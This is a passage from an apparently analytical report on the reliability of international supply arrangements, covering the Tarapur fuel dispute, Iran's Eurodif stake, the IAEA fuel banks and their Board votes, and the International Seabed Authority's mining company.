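The new condition applied to existing supply agreements after a grace period. It covered licence applications filed after 10 September 1979, and earlier ones if the first shipment was due on or after 10 March 1980. Joseph Nye, then a State Department official, had objected to this as an "18-month guillotine". A House committee expected India and South Africa to be most affected.

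The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent American agency, decided on export licences. If it could not find that an application met the criteria, it had to refer the application to the President, who could authorise the export anyway. Congress could then stop the shipment only if both chambers voted against it. The NRC first referred an application, from India, in April 1978, and President Carter approved it three days later. The House voted 227 to 181 against overturning his decision.

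Two further applications, from September 1978 and August 1979, covered 39,718 kilograms of fuel. The State Department argued that they were exempt from the new condition because their first shipments had been planned for dates before the deadline. Bickwit (1980), the NRC's general counsel, advised in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act* that this interpretation was "not defensible". He pointed to a 1975 application to send highly enriched uranium to South Africa. By the State Department's reasoning, the government could approve it five years later without full-scope safeguards because the applicant had once planned an early delivery.

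*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski) to President Carter* says the NRC voted unanimously against the licences for exports to India. Carter overruled the NRC on 19 June 1980. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) told Congress that India might otherwise claim that the United States had broken the agreement and that this freed India to reprocess the fuel it already had. He also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

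Two NRC commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, had described the same danger in March 1979, in views attached to Bickwit's memo. Successive Indian governments had tied their obligations to continued American supply, so a cut-off might also end American control over fuel already at Tarapur. The commissioners thought this was a reason for the NRC not to approve exports, because it could not be sure India's promises would last, while Carter thought it was a reason to keep exporting.

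Both foreign affairs committees voted against the shipment on 10 September, the Senate's by 8 to 7, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate* (1980) reports. The House rejected it on 18 September by 298 to 98. Six days later the Senate voted 48 to 46 against blocking it, so the sale went ahead. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the votes quotes a newspaper report that Carter telephoned several wavering senators from Air Force One.

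Even this victory did not give India a dependable supply. Frank Church, who chaired the Senate committee, had asked for a written assurance that the administration would hold back the second shipment until Tarapur needed it (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*). In October India's foreign minister, Narasimha Rao, said Tarapur needed the shipment now and that earlier delays had kept the station below full capacity (Muskie, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*).

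The United States and India amended their agreement in November 1982, and France took over as supplier. France stopped when the agreement expired in 1993. By then, France also required full-scope safeguards. China supplied fuel from 1995, followed by Russia in 2001. Tarapur kept running, but its fuel supply depended on India finding a government willing to sell.

### Did the United States break its promise?

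The American argument was that India's test had changed the situation. When the United States promised fuel in 1963, it did not expect India to explode a device that might have used American material. The Tarapur agreement banned military uses but did not mention peaceful explosions, and Gilinsky and Bradford could cite only an "implied understanding" that India would not use the exports for them. A government that finds such a gap has good reason to want stricter terms. Senate opponents of the shipment said that allowing it would "eviscerate" American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, according to an Associated Press report in The Michigan Daily, *India to receive uranium* (1980).

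India argued that a country cannot rewrite a binding agreement by passing a law at home. *Breach of an agreement*, an Indian newspaper editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, accepted Prime Minister Morarji Desai's view that the United States had not formally broken the deal, but argued that it had done so in essence. The new condition concerned plants that the United States had mostly not supplied and that India had never agreed to open to inspection.

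The wording of the agreement mostly supports India. The clause on reactor equipment makes American exports subject to American laws and licences, but the clause on fuel has no such reservation and leaves delivery terms to a separate contract. The United States could suspend the agreement if India violated the safeguards provisions and did not correct the violation, but Carter's message in 1980 accepted that the proposed exports met all the applicable statutory criteria. Under a general rule of treaty law, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. The United States had a reasonable case for wanting a different agreement, but a weak one for changing this agreement unilaterally, especially when India had promised not to use another supplier's fuel.

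### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif, a joint company founded in 1973, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion at a plant in southern France. Lowry (2013), in *How France is entwinned with Iranian*, writes that Iran acquired Sweden's 10% share in 1975. Iran held its stake through Sofidif, a company it owned jointly with France. According to a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Sofidif owned 25% of Eurodif and Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which gave Iran an indirect share of 10%. France held 28% of Eurodif directly and another 15% through Sofidif.

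Iran had also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant. According to the fullest account, Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the loan would have entitled Iran to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran prepaid another $180 million for enrichment services.

Arms Control Today puts the plant's output at 8 million separative work units, a measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium. Iran's tenth would have been 800,000 units, enough to fuel six or seven large power reactors at very roughly 120,000 units each a year. Iran had no working power reactor, and the Shah had been planning for a future nuclear industry.

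After the 1979 revolution, Iran cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, while France argued that Iran owed money for the services it had ordered and cancelled. French companies tried to have the courts freeze the loan repayments so that they could recover their losses from that money. The law report *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) gives the issue as whether a foreign state's immunity protected such money, and refers to Iran's "repudiation" of the agreements.

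MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987) reports that France agreed to repay $330 million of the loan and refer the dispute to arbitration, and that the Iranian parliament approved this in May 1987. Negotiators were close to a final settlement in July 1991 when Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, asked at the last minute for enriched uranium. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*, French newspapers reported that Paris refused and said Iran had no obvious civilian need for the uranium. One of them noted that France had just announced its intention to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

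The two sides settled at the end of 1991. Iran got $1.6 billion in total for the loan and interest, French firms received compensation, and Iran kept its indirect shareholding. American consumer prices were by then about 2.8 times their 1974 level, so on these figures Iran got back much less in real terms than it had lent.

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Cancelling the enrichment orders and stopping payments, 1979 | Iran |
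| Keeping most of the loan while French claims were unresolved, 1979 to 1991 | France |
| Asking for enriched uranium under the old contract, 1991 | Iran |
| Refusing it, on the grounds that the contract had expired in 1990 | France |

Other accounts put more blame on France. The Stimson Center's *Past Broken Promises Make No Uranium Enrichment a Deal Breaker for Iran* says that the Europeans "reneged" after the revolution, and does not mention Iran's cancellation in that passage. According to Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant*, Iran demanded its 10% in 1981 and France refused. If so, France refused much earlier than the 1991 talks suggest, though still after Iran had cancelled. According to the Washington Institute, Iranian officials also allege that Eurodif withheld the uranium because the United States pressured France.

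The evidence supports only part of Iran's complaint against France. Iran ended the original deal itself, so France did not break a promise by delivering no fuel in 1979 and 1980. France later refused to resume the deal, for reasons that included the expired contract and concern about weapons. Iran could fairly complain that France kept using a plant built with Iranian money and took twelve years to settle the debt. Its claim to the fuel seems weaker, because it had cancelled its orders and demanded its loan back.

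### Licences and shares

A supplier can keep a promise of fuel only if every government whose licence it needs agrees. Carter wanted to ship the fuel to Tarapur, but he had to overrule the NRC and then came within two senators of losing in Congress. The French company could not have supplied Iran against the French government's wishes, and Iran's uranium would also have needed Euratom's permission to leave the Community. An international body that owned AI chips would face the same problem if it needed national export licences to move them.

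Adding partners to a single supply route can therefore make it less reliable. Suppose two governments each have a one in ten chance of refusing, independently. If a shipment needs licences from both, it fails 19% of the time, but if either government can supply the buyer alone, the buyer gets nothing only 1% of the time. Tarapur's agreement excluded alternative suppliers until the United States accepted a French replacement in 1982.

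Suppliers often refuse together, so a buyer with a dozen potential suppliers may lose nearly all of them under one common rule. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains that American law and the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, restricted nuclear trade with India because it had nuclear weapons but was not a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

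Owning shares in an enrichment company does not guarantee a supply of fuel. Shareholders normally get dividends and a say in the company's affairs, but a right to uranium has to come from a supply contract and an export licence. A French text of uncertain origin, reposted by Akhbarboom, says that the 1991 accords gave Iran no access to Eurodif's technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif's role was limited to sitting on Eurodif's supervisory board and collecting its share of the dividends.

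Eurodif was also a weaker partnership than Urenco, the enrichment company set up by Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Arms Control Today notes that French law alone governed Eurodif, whereas Urenco operated under an agreement among its three governments. French engineers ran the plant and kept the technology from the other partners. This helped prevent the spread of enrichment know-how, but it meant that a foreign shareholder that fell out with France had little influence over the plant. Fuel stored in Iran would have been more useful to Iran than a larger shareholding, but it would also have worried France and the United States more.

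### Cause or justification?

Iranian officials say they can never again rely exclusively on foreign fuel, and have cited Eurodif to argue for making it at home. India drew a narrower lesson about the terms on which it should buy fuel. Its 2008 safeguards agreement with the IAEA (reproduced in Chellaney 2008, *Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part I*) ties inspections to uninterrupted access to fuel from companies in several countries. It also mentions support for a strategic reserve to last the lifetime of India's reactors, and India's right to take "corrective measures" if foreign supplies stop.

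Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, thought India was still exposed because the United States had kept the right to suspend both fuel supplies and its consent to reprocessing. He cited Tarapur, "left high and dry" in the 1970s, as a warning.

The Tarapur dispute could not have caused India's national programme, because India had already separated plutonium for its 1974 test, four years before the American law. *U.S.-India safeguards dispute* calls India's dependence on American supplies almost negligible. Of the fifteen major Indian nuclear facilities it counts as operating or under construction, the United States had supplied only Tarapur, and twelve were outside IAEA safeguards. Most of India's later power reactors used natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. But the dispute gave Indian governments a strong argument for keeping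 that independence, and it seems to have directly influenced what they asked for in 2008.

The timing is less clear for Iran. According to the Stimson Center, the Shah wanted to make fuel before the revolution, but the United States persuaded him to import it. Iran began acquiring centrifuge designs from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan in the 1980s, so the refusal of 1991 cannot have started its enrichment programme. An earlier French refusal could have contributed, if the 1981 date is right. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* examines Iran under the Shah and several other countries, and finds that deeper trends influenced decisions about making fuel more than American diplomacy did.

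Iran's bad experience with Eurodif is a reason to want a domestic supply of reactor fuel, but it does not explain how highly Iran has enriched its uranium. Mint's *Iran-US war* reports an IAEA assessment that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to as much as 60%, far above the level of power-reactor fuel.

Iranian officials do not always defend enrichment by citing the need for fuel. In February 2026 the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Mohammad Eslami, said that any nuclear activity needs fuel (Pravda's *Nikto nemôže Iránu zobrať právo na obohacovanie uránu, protestuje Irán*). But that month the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, defended enrichment as a matter of sovereignty, saying "no one has the right to dictate our behavior" (The Yeshiva World's *We Will Not Surrender*). The foreign ministry had already ruled out replacing enrichment in Iran with a multinational consortium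 (Iran International's *Consortium cannot replace enrichment inside Iran, says Tehran*, 2025). A more reliable foreign supply, such as a fuel bank, might answer Eslami's argument but would not address Araghchi's claim to sovereignty.

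## Can a fuel bank make supply trustworthy, and why did non-aligned states object?

A fuel bank is a store of enriched uranium for countries whose usual suppliers have cut them off. The original idea for the IAEA included something similar. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments contribute uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would guard it and share it out for peaceful uses. The Agency opened in 1957 with the legal powers to do this, but for the next fifty years it mostly inspected nuclear material owned by others.

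### The IAEA's unused powers

Under the IAEA's Statute, a member may offer the Agency as much special fissile material as it thinks advisable and may keep storing it at home. Once it has offered the material, the member must deliver it without delay to any member the Agency names, and cannot dictate which project uses it. The Agency can also acquire its own plants if it finds the existing ones inadequate or their terms unsatisfactory.

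The Statute goes further where the Agency helps a country with a nuclear project. The Agency can require that country to deposit any plutonium it does not need, to prevent it from building up a stockpile. It must return the plutonium promptly when the country has an approved use for it. If the country breaks its commitments and does not correct the breach, the Agency can take back the material and equipment. If most countries had built their nuclear industries with the Agency's help, it would have had the authority to allocate much of the world's reactor fuel and would have held a good deal of plutonium.

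But governments did not have to give the Agency anything, and they found it more useful to deal with each other directly. The United States initially offered the Agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. In 1963 the United States promised the Tarapur station alone nearly three times what it had offered the Agency. A direct sale let the supplier choose its customers and set its own terms, and buyers had little reason to go through an intermediary while uranium was plentiful.

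Inspection, meanwhile, gained a much stronger legal basis when the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. The treaty obliged every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material, whoever had supplied it. The standard inspection agreements left out the power to demand deposits of plutonium. Governments studied fuel banks, regional plants and plutonium storage in the 1970s and 1980s, but Yudin writes that these efforts produced no results, largely for lack of political will.

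Interest revived after a secret Iranian enrichment plant was exposed in 2003. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, worried that a country that had mastered enrichment could make weapons within months if it felt less secure. He asked for proposals, and governments, companies and one private organisation produced about a dozen. Two of these led to physical stocks of uranium.

### Two stores of uranium

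The first was the Russian reserve at Angarsk, and the second was the IAEA's own LEU Bank in Kazakhstan.

| | Angarsk | LEU Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 120 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Complete since | November 2010 | December 2019 |
| Who paid | Russia | Donors |
| Title before a release | Russia | IAEA |
| Who guards it | Russia | Kazakhstan and the plant's operator |
| Price to the buyer | Average market price in the month before the request | Full cost of restocking |
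| Route out | Russia delivers to St Petersburg | By train through a neighbouring country |

The reserve was a fairly cheap way for Russia to make a diplomatic point. Russia already had the enrichment plant, and according to Khlopkov in Yudin's volume, it had spent only about $1 million on the storage building by the end of 2010. The IAEA valued the uranium at roughly $250 million when it signed the agreement with Russia in March 2010, but Russia can still sell the uranium one day if nobody draws on it.

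The LEU Bank took longer because its backers had to find the money and a host. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, pledged $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments found another $100 million and that the IAEA's Board approved the plan within two years. Horner and Meier, in *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA*, list pledges of $49.5 million from the United States, up to €25 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. The last pledge came in March 2009, but the Board had still not agreed, and the Initiative extended its deadline three times. NucNet reports that the $150 million should cover the bank's costs for about 20 years.

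The IAEA bought its uranium from the French company Orano and from Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state nuclear company. It received 32 full cylinders in October 2019 and 28 more in December. The cylinders are stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in north-eastern Kazakhstan.

### How many reloads?

Operators of a large reactor usually replace about a third of its fuel at a time. The IAEA calculates that the 90 tonnes in its fuel bank would typically fill a 1,000-megawatt reactor once or reload it three times. Russia counts its own 120-tonne reserve as two full loads. That would make six reloads, for a total of nine from the two stores.

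The Russian count looks high, however. Its 120 tonnes is the weight of uranium hexafluoride, which is about a third fluorine, so it contains roughly 81 tonnes of uranium. Sixty full standard cylinders at Ulba would hold about 90 tonnes of uranium, excluding the fluorine. If the IAEA's ratio is right, the Angarsk uranium would provide just under three reloads, and the total would be nearer six.

A country with one large reactor could therefore keep it running for several years, long enough to find another supplier. The stores would help a country with a large fleet much less. Ukraine had 15 power reactors when Khlopkov was writing, and if each took one reload a year, it would empty both stores in about five months.

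### From cut-off to reactor

The IAEA will release uranium from the LEU Bank only if the applicant meets five criteria:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to one of its nuclear power plants;
- it cannot get LEU from the market, from another government or in any other way;
- the IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material;
- the Board has no safeguards issue concerning it under consideration;
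- it has a full-scope safeguards agreement, which will also cover the uranium it receives.

If a government's only supplier cancels its next delivery over a political dispute, the government must first try other sellers. It can then apply to the IAEA's Director General, who decides whether it meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. If it does, the government signs a supply agreement and pays in advance. The agreement allows it to use the uranium only as power-reactor fuel, and it may not enrich it further, reprocess it or re-export it without the IAEA's consent. The Ulba plant then prepares the cylinders and sends them by train to a factory that makes the uranium into fuel.

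The Angarsk procedure is similar, though an applicant may find it easier to prove its case. The IAEA would accept a claim of disruption if the evidence appeared to support it and no clear information contradicted it. Russia also promised in the agreement to issue every export licence the shipment needs. On paper, this prevents the problem that delayed American deliveries to Tarapur, where fuel had been promised but not yet licensed for export.

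Getting the uranium out of Kazakhstan may be harder than getting approval, because the country is landlocked. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* reports that the Board approved a transit agreement with the host agreement. The IAEA has arrangements with both Russia and China. The first delivery from France went by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and then by train (World Nuclear News, *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*). The journey took more than four weeks. An IAEA official said afterwards that the delivery had given the Agency confidence in using the route for a customer. A customer that Russia had cut off might have less confidence in that route, and would probably want its shipment to go through China.

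Neither reserve supplies finished fuel. Harvey points out in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* that the Russian proposal did not specify who would make the pellets or adjust the enrichment if a reactor needed a different level. A government that wanted to stop a reactor could put pressure on the fuel factory instead of the uranium supply. This matters most for reactor designs that only one or two companies can make fuel for.

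### The Board's two votes

The Board first considered detailed plans for both reserves in June 2009. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mainly African, Asian and Latin American countries, refused to move on to the drafting stage. In August Washington cabled its embassies in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malaysia and South Africa, asking them to find out what these governments disliked. The US State Department's *Nuclear Fuel Banks* (2009) called this a "listening campaign". In November Russia asked for a vote on Angarsk, and all five governments voted against it.

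| | Angarsk, 27 November 2009 | LEU Bank, 3 December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 23 | 28 |
| Against | 8: Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Venezuela | None |
| Abstaining | 3: India, Kenya, Turkey | 6: Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia, Venezuela |
| Absent | Azerbaijan | Pakistan |

Both votes were unusual, since the Board has traditionally decided by consensus. The country-by-country record in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* shows that the shift between them was only partly due to states changing their positions. Of the eight original opponents, Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board by the second vote, four abstained, and Pakistan stayed away, which AFP's *UN watchdog approves nuclear fuel bank* (2010) describes as a gesture to dissociate itself from the project.

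India and Kenya moved from abstention to support. India would not qualify for the bank's uranium, because it keeps some of its nuclear plants closed to inspectors, but it said it would like to take part as a supplier. An American official told Horner that the bank was too small to be useful to India anyway, and thought the vote reflected closer nuclear ties between the two countries. A European diplomat said the Americans had lobbied hard after the Angarsk vote, when some members felt that Russia had given them too little time.

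### Does Article IV protect enrichment?

Non-aligned governments began their case with Article IV of the NPT, which recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they keep to the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons. The article does not mention enrichment, but these governments argued that making fuel is part of producing nuclear energy, so the right must include enrichment.

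This is a reasonable interpretation. The treaty forbids weapons but not centrifuges, and Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have all enriched uranium as members without nuclear weapons. The United States has generally denied that the article creates a specific right to enrich, but it has not claimed that these countries broke the treaty. A right to receive the technology is harder to derive. Article IV promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, but supplier governments have always judged for themselves what is possible.

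The sponsors mostly argued that enrichment was risky whoever did it, and avoided arguing about the law. In May 2009 the Non-Aligned Movement rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful activities because of their "alleged 'sensitivity'". Brazil's ambassador told the IAEA's General Conference that nobody should view the exercise of a right with suspicion. The IAEA's staff answered that the Board had already classified enrichment and reprocessing as sensitive. Corey Hinderstein of the Nuclear Threat Initiative added that a country with honest intentions today may have a different government later. Her point is strong, but it applies equally to the countries that already enrich.

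### Would assurances become a condition?

The critics also had good reason to fear that an offer of fuel would turn into a demand to give up enrichment. In 2004 President Bush proposed reliable access to fuel for countries that would "renounce" enrichment and reprocessing, and a ban on selling the equipment to countries without working plants. A reserve the United States offered in 2005 and a plan from six supplier countries in 2006 would also have limited what participants could do at home.

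Russia started with the same idea. Its reserve shares a site with the International Uranium Enrichment Center, a company that Russia and Kazakhstan founded in 2007 to sell enrichment services to its member countries. An early draft of the company's founding agreement admitted only countries without enrichment plants. Khlopkov says the negotiators removed this condition shortly before the signing, after Argentina, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine had made clear that they would not give up the right to enrich. Some of these countries were close American allies, so the objection did not come only from non-aligned states.

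The sponsors responded with explicit guarantees. Under the 2009 resolution, the Angarsk reserve would "in no way" affect members' rights under Article IV. Under the IAEA's plan for the LEU Bank, which Horner quotes, members' rights, including the right to build or expand their own fuel production, "shall not in any way be compromised or diminished". A country would not have to give up a national fuel cycle to be eligible, and the bank would add to the country's existing options.

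This wording binds the IAEA but not governments that sell reactors and fuel. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Any other supplier could ask for the same promise and cite the bank as a reason to accept it. Charles Curtis, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, acknowledged that many governments still suspected the bank was a "first step to legislating a limitation" on the fuel cycle.

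The guarantees also did not address the Non-Aligned Movement's objection, stated in May 2009, to discouraging enrichment as well as prohibiting it. In its cable, the US State Department explained that an assured supply would help persuade countries that they did not need to use their right to enrich, so the critics were correct about the sponsors' motive. It is less clear that they should have minded, since a country that buys fuel because it is cheap and dependable has lost nothing it wanted.

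### The suppliers' market

Some governments also suspected the suppliers of forming a cartel. Horner and Meier note that every proposal up to 2009 came from countries that sold enriched uranium or might do so, while potential customers were indifferent or critical. If newcomers agreed never to enrich, the existing companies would keep the market to themselves. India had made a related complaint in 1948, when it objected to giving up control of uranium while other countries kept their oil.

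The sponsors replied that the reserves were for emergencies only and would sell fuel at market prices. Stocks of six to nine reloads are also far too small to control a market that supplies several hundred reactors. This objection is therefore weak against the banks, but stronger against the wider policy of keeping enrichment in few hands. That policy favours the companies already in business, even if governments adopt it purely to prevent the spread of weapons.

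The Angarsk enrichment centre shows how little a partner may get. By 2011 Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia each had, or were about to receive, a 10% share, with dividends and a guaranteed 60,000 separative work units a year, about half of what one large reactor needs. Russia intends to keep a majority, and the founding agreement prohibits it from passing on any enrichment technology. These terms are better than Iran's in Eurodif because the shares carry a right to enrichment services, but the partners are still customers of a plant that Russia owns and runs.

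### Who counts as eligible?

The last main objection was that politics would decide who received the uranium. Taous Feroukhi of Algeria, who chaired the Board in June 2009, reported doubts about the criteria and about the credibility of the mechanism that would trigger a release. Members also asked about natural uranium, because a store of enriched uranium is no use in reactors that run on natural uranium.

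Russia's ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, replied that the Director General would decide and "no one can interfere with this process". This is true of individual releases. The Board does not vote on each shipment, and neither reserve requires the applicant to accept the more intrusive inspections of the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

The Board can still keep a country out because an applicant is ineligible while the Board has a safeguards issue concerning it under consideration. A majority could therefore disqualify a country for years by leaving such an issue open, without ever discussing its fuel. Ten of the Board's 35 seats go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, many of which sell fuel or reactors. The rule is sensible when a country is hiding something, and the IAEA could hardly supply uranium to a government it was investigating. But it lets governments that might cut off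 a country's fuel help decide whether that country qualifies for replacement fuel.

This objection seems the best founded of the four. The sponsors could have met it more fully by making eligibility depend on a published finding by the inspectors and setting a deadline for the Board to resolve any open question.

### Why has nobody used the reserves?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of a release from either reserve. This could mean that the reserves have deterred cut-offs, or that nobody has needed them.

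The idea that a fuel bank deters political cutoffs is at least coherent. A government that withholds fuel for political reasons hopes to stop the customer's reactors or make its leaders give way. If the customer can get a replacement from the IAEA, the supplier loses a sale and its reputation and gains very little. A bank that deterred every cutoff might never release any fuel, and the IAEA did design it "to be used rarely".

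An irrelevant bank would also have gone unused. When the Angarsk store opened, World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* quoted a prediction that it was "very unlikely ever to be utilised", because a country would first have to be refused by every possible supplier. Deterrence explains the lack of use only if some supplier was willing to cut off an eligible customer but held back because of the bank, and it is hard to find such a supplier. Even in the two famous disputes of the 1970s, neither customer would have qualified for the bank's fuel, since India had not opened all its plants to inspection and Iran had no working power reactor to refuel.

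Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a better test. European power companies that wanted to replace Russian fuel found other suppliers, although at much higher prices. Because they could still buy fuel, they did not meet the LEU Bank's criteria. The market was mainly responsible for keeping reactors running, as the Board had expected when it noted in 2009 that a well-functioning market already assured supplies.

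Irrelevance is therefore the better explanation so far. The LEU Bank may still be worth having, because it costs about $7.5 million a year ($150 million over 20 years) and could be very useful to a small country with one reactor and few allies. But the sponsors also hoped it would persuade countries not to enrich, and no government seems to have given up an enrichment programme because of either reserve.

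### A consortium with Iran

The reserves were of little use to Iran, the country that had done most to revive the idea. Iran's safeguards violations made it ineligible. After the 2010 vote, its foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, said Iran would agree to a fuel bank if the bank had a branch there, according to the Iran Times. Harvey had already thought Iran unlikely to scrap its expensive, fortified enrichment plants for access to a reserve.

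Negotiators returned to the question of location in 2025, this time with proposals for a regional consortium that would own an enrichment plant. In May, during Omani-mediated talks between Iran and the United States, press reports described an Iranian idea for a joint company with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose plant would be in Iran. At the end of the month the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent a counter-proposal for a consortium. Accounts differed on whether it would let Iran keep enriching at low levels until the new plant was ready, and on 2 June President Trump said he would allow no enrichment.

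Iran was willing to discuss a consortium in addition to its own enrichment, but would not accept one as a replacement. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. In February 2026 Iran was still claiming sovereignty over enrichment. That claim is compatible with a consortium in Iran, but not with one that moves enrichment abroad.

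If the plant were in Iran, the partners would own it jointly, but Iran would have physical control. Foreign engineers there could give early warning if Iran raised the enrichment level or told them to leave, but they could not prevent either. Russia's approach at Angarsk, selling shares while keeping the technology secret, would not help because Iran already knows how to build centrifuges. If the plant were in another Gulf state, Iran would own a share of a foreign plant, as it did with Eurodif, and would rely on the host to let fuel shipments leave.

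## What was the International Seabed Authority given, and what became of its mining company?

Iran and the United States could not agree on whose territory should host a shared enrichment plant, a question that does not arise on the deep ocean floor because it has no host state. About half of the world's seabed, which lawyers call the Area, lies beyond national jurisdiction, which usually ends 200 nautical miles from shore or somewhat further out. Parts of the Area hold polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. The best-known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, four to six kilometres down in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

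In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the most technically advanced countries might divide up the seabed, and proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. In 1982 negotiators finished a general treaty on the oceans, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Part XI set up the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to control mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. It also gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise.

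### Who owns a nodule?

Under the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, no state may claim sovereignty over the Area, and no state, company or person may appropriate any part of it. All rights in its resources belong to "mankind as a whole", and the Authority acts on mankind's behalf. The Authority is therefore closer to a trustee than an owner. It cannot sell the seabed, and it must share the proceeds of mining fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

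A nodule on the seabed belongs to nobody in particular, but a mining company with a contract gains title to it on recovery and can then sell it. By contrast, title to enriched uranium under Euratom passes from the company to the Community.

Nobody has custody of nodules under four kilometres of water, and the Authority has no fleet to guard them. Its main power is allocation authority, the right to decide who may explore or mine each site. Its contracts give the holder an exclusive right to the minerals named in them, and they are hard to revoke. According to the treaty text published by the United Nations, the Authority can suspend or end a contract only if the holder commits serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, or defies a final legal ruling. It must normally give the holder a chance to go to court first.

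### Two mines from every survey

Developing countries wanted the Authority to do all the mining itself, while industrial countries wanted it to license their companies. They compromised on a parallel system, in which both outside companies and the Authority's own company, the Enterprise, would mine. Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, helped win support for the compromise in 1976 by offering to help finance the Enterprise.

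On paper, the Enterprise would mine the seabed and transport, process and sell the minerals. The Authority's member states would elect the Enterprise's fifteen-member board, which could not take instructions from governments. Under the United Nations (1982) text, the Enterprise would receive "such funds as it may require to carry out its functions".

The Enterprise would get its mine sites from its competitors. A company applying for a contract had to offer enough seabed for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value. The Authority would then choose one part to reserve.

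| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Size (square kilometres) | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Nodules per square metre (kilograms) | 10 | 7.5 |
| Total nodules (million tonnes) | 600 | 600 |

If the nodules contain the same metals, the two parts are worth roughly the same, although the south is a third larger. The company gives the Authority its maps, samples and metal measurements for both. The Authority has 45 days to choose, or 90 if it asks an expert to check that the data are complete. If it takes the north, the company gets a contract for the south, and the north becomes a reserved area when both sides sign. The Enterprise then has a surveyed site without having paid for the survey.

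The company has little to gain from an unfair division. If it knows that the north holds 800 million tonnes and the south 400 million, it could report 600 million for each, but it cannot tell which part the Authority will take. On average it would still get 600 million tonnes, and it might lose the contract if anyone discovered the lie. The rule works less well if the company can guess which part the Authority will prefer.

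The Enterprise has first choice of every reserved area. If it does not want one, a developing country can apply to mine there, either directly or through a company it sponsors. The company must be under the effective control of developing countries.

### Why did industrial countries refuse?

The conference adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. President Reagan announced in July that the United States would not sign. He objected to Part XI but accepted most of the rest of the treaty, including the rules on navigation.

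One objection was to the production limit, which protected countries that mined the same metals on land. For up to 25 years, the total annual nickel output of seabed miners could not exceed the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before seabed mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that. If the world used a million tonnes a year and consumption grew by 3% annually, the ceiling in the first year of mining would be about 180,000 tonnes. The treaty reserved 38,000 tonnes of this for the Enterprise, and no other mine could produce more than 46,500. That left room for three private mines of the largest size. The Authority could therefore turn away a fourth company simply because its nickel would compete with mines on land, although the limit was not severe for an industry that did not yet exist.

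Companies would also have to share their technology. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment and know-how on the open market, a contractor had to supply its own on fair and reasonable commercial terms. This duty lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. A contractor could use an outside firm's technology that was not generally available only if that firm made the same promise. The Enterprise would have paid for what it got, but contractors would have lost the freedom firms normally have to refuse to sell to a competitor.

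Member states were to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Each state's share would follow the scale used for the UN budget, of which the United States then paid 25%. For a $1 billion mine, the American government would have lent a competitor of American companies about $125 million without interest and guaranteed another $125 million of its debts.

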